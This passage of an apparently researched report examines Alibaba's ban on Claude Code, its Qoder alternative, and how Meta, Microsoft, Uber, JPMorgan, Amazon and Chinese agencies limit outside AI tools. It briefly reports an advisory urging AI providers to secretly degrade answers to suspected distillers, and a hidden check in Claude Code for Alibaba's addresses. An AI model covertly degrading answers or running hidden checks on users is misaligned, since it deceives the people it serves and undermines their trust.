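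The Commerce Department tightened those controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule makes it harder for these companies, including Alibaba, to rent the chips they need for training, but it does not forbid them to query Claude.

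The September advisory left most of the defence to AI companies. The agencies recommended that companies improve detection, share more information, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. Anthropic's critics had raised a similar complaint about the marker. SecureWorld adds that competing AI companies have no established system for sharing what they find, although the advisory depends on one.

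Just Security argues that the government should use its existing legal powers in stages to counter distillation. Anthropic's September report describes account bans, identity checks and technical safeguards against Alibaba and the other laboratories, but no lawsuit.

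## Qoder, and limits on outside coding tools at other companies

Alibaba recommended that its programmers replace Claude Code with Qoder, a coding agent that it develops and sells. The company launched Qoder in August 2025 and claimed more than five million users by May 2026, according to Chen.

### What Qoder does and who can buy it

Qoder comes as a desktop editor, a command-line program and a plugin for JetBrains's programming software, according to Alibaba Cloud's May 2026 help page, *Qoder*. The command-line program is the closest to Claude Code. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and Qoder breaks the job into steps, edits several files and shows what it is changing. Geekflare, which covered the free preview, also describes a feature called Repo Wiki, which explains a project's structure and dependencies so that a team doesn't have to rely on one engineer for that knowledge.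 In Quest mode, Qoder turns a written specification into code. According to *Qoder AI IDE Review*, Qoder's makers want developers to hand over complete tasks and concentrate on clarifying requirements and checking results.

Most of the models available in Qoder come from companies other than Alibaba. Around the time of the ban, Qoder's *Model* listed seven that users of the command-line program could select. Two were Alibaba's own Qwen models, and the rest came from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. By November Qoder had ten models from the same five developers, including Qwen4-Max and Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Users can also choose a tier, such as "Auto" or "Ultimate", and let Qoder pick the model. The documentation does not name the models behind each tier, so it does not strictly rule out an American one.

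Other Chinese coding tools offered American models. ByteDance's Trae dropped Claude in November 2025 because of Anthropic's ownership rule, but planned to keep using models from OpenAI and Google, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025).

Anthropic has accused the developers of several of these models, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling Claude. If the accusations are correct, an Alibaba programmer who switched to Qoder may still benefit indirectly from some of Claude's abilities.

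Individuals and companies can buy Qoder directly or through Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace. The version for mainland China, Qoder CN, was called Tongyi Lingma until 20 May 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Billing* lists an individual Pro subscription at 59 yuan a month (about $9) and the standard company edition at 99 yuan per user (about $15). Resellers in China have offered Claude subscriptions for as little as $12 a month, so few programmers who prefer Claude would switch to Qoder for its price alone.

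Qoder's own rules against resale forbid users to relay the service or share access with third parties. If Qoder suspects a user of doing either, it may restrict their access or change which models they can use.

### How Qoder compares with Claude Code

Two recent independent tests of coding agents give results for Claude Code but not for Qoder. Dogan's *AI Coding Benchmark* compared 17 tools in August 2026, and Claude Code scored third highest. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 difficult tasks, allows an indirect comparison because its team ran one of Qoder's models inside Claude Code.

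| Model | Program | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Codex | 34.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 14.6% |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) | Claude Code | 5.1% |

Qoder offered GLM 5.2 in July. In the same coding program, Fable 5 passed more than six times as many tasks as GLM 5.2, and Opus 4.8 passed about four times as many. The gap between Claude Code and Qoder could be smaller, because GLM 5.2 may work better in a program designed for it, and because Qoder also offered Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, which are not in these results. Qoder has since replaced most of the models on its July list, so the scores are a better guide to the choice Alibaba's programmers had that summer than to the one they have now.

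Developers' accounts also favour Claude. Alibaba employees who used Claude Code told a reader of ChinAI that "the model is better than what they get in Qoder". Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all have coding tools, but according to the Zhihu post that Ding translated, their own programmers rarely use them.

Market figures suggest that Qoder is much more popular. Ding cites a report by the research firm IDC that gives it 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools. He could not find the full method, but guesses that IDC surveyed companies. If so, it would have counted the tools that employers provide and missed employees who used Claude Code instead.

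Alibaba's own figure has a similar weakness. Alibaba Cloud's *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* claims that over 100,000 of the group's employees have "fully integrated" Qoder's products into their daily work. These products include QoderWork, which helps with writing and slides, so the figure does not show how many programmers had chosen Qoder for code.

### The outside tools that Alibaba paid for

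Less than four months before the ban, Alibaba was encouraging its staff to use AI tools from other companies. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI business under new group* (2026), which cites a 17 March report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, Alibaba had begun giving employees free token quotas and would reimburse them for buying outside development tools or its own Coding Plan, a subscription to AI models. *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan* reports that Qoder was already free to staff under the internal plan. Programmers who claimed reimbursement for Claude Code therefore preferred it to a tool they could use for free without a claim.

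Neither account gives a limit on claims, states how much engineers spent, or mentions Claude by name. But Guo Tao, the outside specialist whom Yicai interviewed, said that Alibaba's programmers often used Claude Code and that the company had encouraged the use of foreign tools.

Other Chinese companies had similar arrangements. Arise News, citing the Financial Times, reports that Ant employees reached corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to the company's Singapore entity. The Financial Times also reported that ByteDance "does not facilitate access to Claude", although its engineers could claim the cost of personal subscriptions and use them through a VPN.

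### What the ban cost Alibaba and what it gained

The main harm was probably slower or poorer work by programmers who had relied on Claude. Nobody has published figures on their output before and after 10 July, so its size is unknown. Programmers who could still use Codex may have lost little, since OpenAI's best model in Codex scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench than Fable 5 in Claude Code. Some of the others would have lost Claude anyway, because Anthropic was closing accounts in China.

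The clearest commercial gain was more captive users for Qoder. The Zhihu post argued that any tool improves with enough users and steady feedback, and that programmers without Claude Code would have to use their employers' tools. Alibaba could see where Qoder failed on the company's own demanding projects and fix those faults before paying customers encountered them. It also no longer had to explain why it reimbursed staff for a competitor's product while selling its own. TechRadar suggested that the ban could be seen as a push for Qoder.

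The marker was real, and Alibaba had grounds to distrust a program with a hidden check for Alibaba's network addresses. Its interest in promoting Qoder does not make the security reason a pretext, but it would make a total ban easier to choose over an upgrade.

Alibaba also had a business interest in Claude Code. Before the ban, Shao and Mo announced in Alizila, Alibaba's corporate news outlet, that a new subscription from its cloud business was fully compatible with Claude Code. Customers could run the program with Qwen and other Chinese models. If they connected it to an address containing "dashscope", an affected version would have written the marker into their requests too, and Alibaba's staff notice did not cover them.

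The ban may also have reduced a risk that Alibaba did not mention in the public part of the notice. A company that develops AI models can accidentally copy a competitor if its engineers use that competitor's coding tool. Meta had begun to worry about this in June.

### Meta's fear of accidental distillation

The Information reviewed internal guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output could get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

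The division was improving MetaCode, the in-house coding assistant that Meta hoped would reduce its dependence on Claude. Its engineers wrote programming challenges for reinforcement learning, according to The State of AI. A challenge of this kind usually consists of a task and a set of tests that check the answer. Claude's output could enter the training data in a few ordinary steps:

1. An engineer asks Claude Code to draft a challenge, or the tests for one.
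2. The engineer adds the result to the collection used for training.
3. Meta's model attempts the challenge many times and receives a reward when its code passes the tests.
4. The model becomes more likely to write code of the kind that Claude's tests accept.

Even if the engineer only wanted to save time, Meta's model would have learned partly from Claude. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing systems. Claude's text may also be hard to find and remove once it is in a large collection of code.

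Meta's engineers may not use AI outputs to create test tasks or for code analysis, and a person must still review the work, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*. Meta told The Information, The Decoder's source, that it had clear rules for responsible use of AI tools.

Ordinary code is another possible route. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta asked thousands of engineers to use MetaCode in their daily work to help improve its models. To the same end, an executive asked engineers across the company for at least one code change a week. If some of them wrote their changes with Claude Code, Claude's habits could reach the model even though nobody had asked Claude for training material.

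Meta did not ban the tools. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) points out that the company still needed them for speed and was asking staff to use products it wanted to replace. Meta also had another reason to use them less. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that a memo sent to about 6,000 employees earlier in June announced budgets and limits on token use.

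Alibaba was in a similar position, since it develops Qwen and Qoder and its programmers used Claude Code. If it trained its models on code from its own staff, some of Claude's output may have reached Qwen unintentionally. That would not explain the fraudulent accounts or the prompt for extracting Claude's reasoning that Anthropic describes. But the possibility gives a company accused of deliberate distillation a good reason to stop its programmers from using Claude at work.

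### Cutbacks over cost and contract terms

Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft began cancelling its employees' Claude Code licences in the spring of 2026 because they were using the tool so much. Microsoft still kept its agreement to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and offer Claude to its cloud customers, and Anthropic remained committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's computing power. But Microsoft also owns GitHub Copilot, which competes with Claude Code.

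Uber, which has no coding agent to sell, limited spending on outside coding tools only because of cost. It had ranked teams by their AI use on internal leaderboards, and then spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Its engineers could still use Claude Code up to the cap.

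JPMorgan Chase removed Claude from the list of approved models for its Hong Kong staff after concerns about the wording of Anthropic's licence, according to TechDefused's *JPMorgan Chase blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic's Claude models*, which relays a Financial Times report. The concern was presumably the staff's location, since Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership does not apply to an American bank. The restriction covered Claude models generally, not only Claude Code.

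Amazon, by contrast, began allowing its engineers to use Claude Code and Codex in May, according to *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* (Orosz, 2026). It had previously kept both tools out to favour its own coding agent, Kiro, according to an automated summary of Orosz's article in PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces capacity crunch*.

### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

The closest precedent for Alibaba's security argument came from the Chinese state. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. OpenClaw is an AI agent that clears emails, books restaurants and checks in for flights for its users. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November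 2025 and later joined OpenAI.

Officials worried about OpenClaw because it needs extensive access to a user's data and can communicate with outside services. An attacker who took control of it could read private files and send them elsewhere. Claude Code has similar capabilities. But the OpenClaw notices concerned the risks of the agent's normal operation, while Alibaba banned Claude Code after the discovery of a hidden function.

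The restrictions varied by organisation. Some told staff to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal, and some extended the ban to personal phones on the company's network, according to Taipei Times (2026). Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms* adds that a few bans also covered the families of military personnel, while some government offices only warned employees about the risks. Private companies such as Tencent and JD.com continued to build OpenClaw into their products, and some local governments planned subsidies for firms that worked with it.

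### Common and unusual features of Alibaba's ban

| Organisation | Restriction | Reported reason | Alternative for staff | Sells a rival product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Ban on Claude Code for all staff | Security: "back-door risks" | Qoder | Yes, Qoder |
| Meta | Limits on Claude Code and Codex in its applied AI division | Accidental distillation | Continued use within limits; MetaCode | Develops AI models; MetaCode is for internal use |
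| Microsoft | Cancelled Claude Code licences | Cost | Unclear | Yes, GitHub Copilot |
| Uber | Monthly spending cap per tool | Cost | Continued use up to the cap | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | No Claude models for Hong Kong staff | Anthropic's usage terms | Other approved models | No |
| Amazon, until May 2026 | Bar on Claude Code and Codex | Preference for its own tool | Kiro | Yes, Kiro |
| Chinese agencies and state firms | Warnings and bans on OpenClaw, mostly on office devices | Data security | None reported | No |

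Like Alibaba, Meta and Amazon steered their programmers towards their own products. Technology companies generally have good reasons to do this, because it saves money, lets them collect feedback and avoids dependence on a competitor. The OpenClaw notices were a recent Chinese precedent for banning software from office devices for security reasons. TechRadar compares Alibaba's order with American technology companies' bans on Chinese tools, but it does not name a company or a tool.

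A company-wide ban combined with a public accusation against the supplier is rarer. Meta, Microsoft and Uber all limited Claude Code without suggesting that it was unsafe, and they had reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Alibaba had no official customer relationship to protect. It also gave up a tool that Anthropic's terms already barred its staff from using, whereas the American technology companies could buy it freely. Those terms also played a part at JPMorgan, where concerns about their wording reportedly led to the restriction, and at Meta, which could have breached them if Claude's output had entered its training data. In the published part of its notice, Alibaba cited only security.

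Alibaba's ban may therefore be harder to reverse than Amazon's. Amazon could let its engineers use Claude Code as soon as it decided that Kiro was not enough. Alibaba would have to trust the program again, and even then Anthropic would refuse to serve it.
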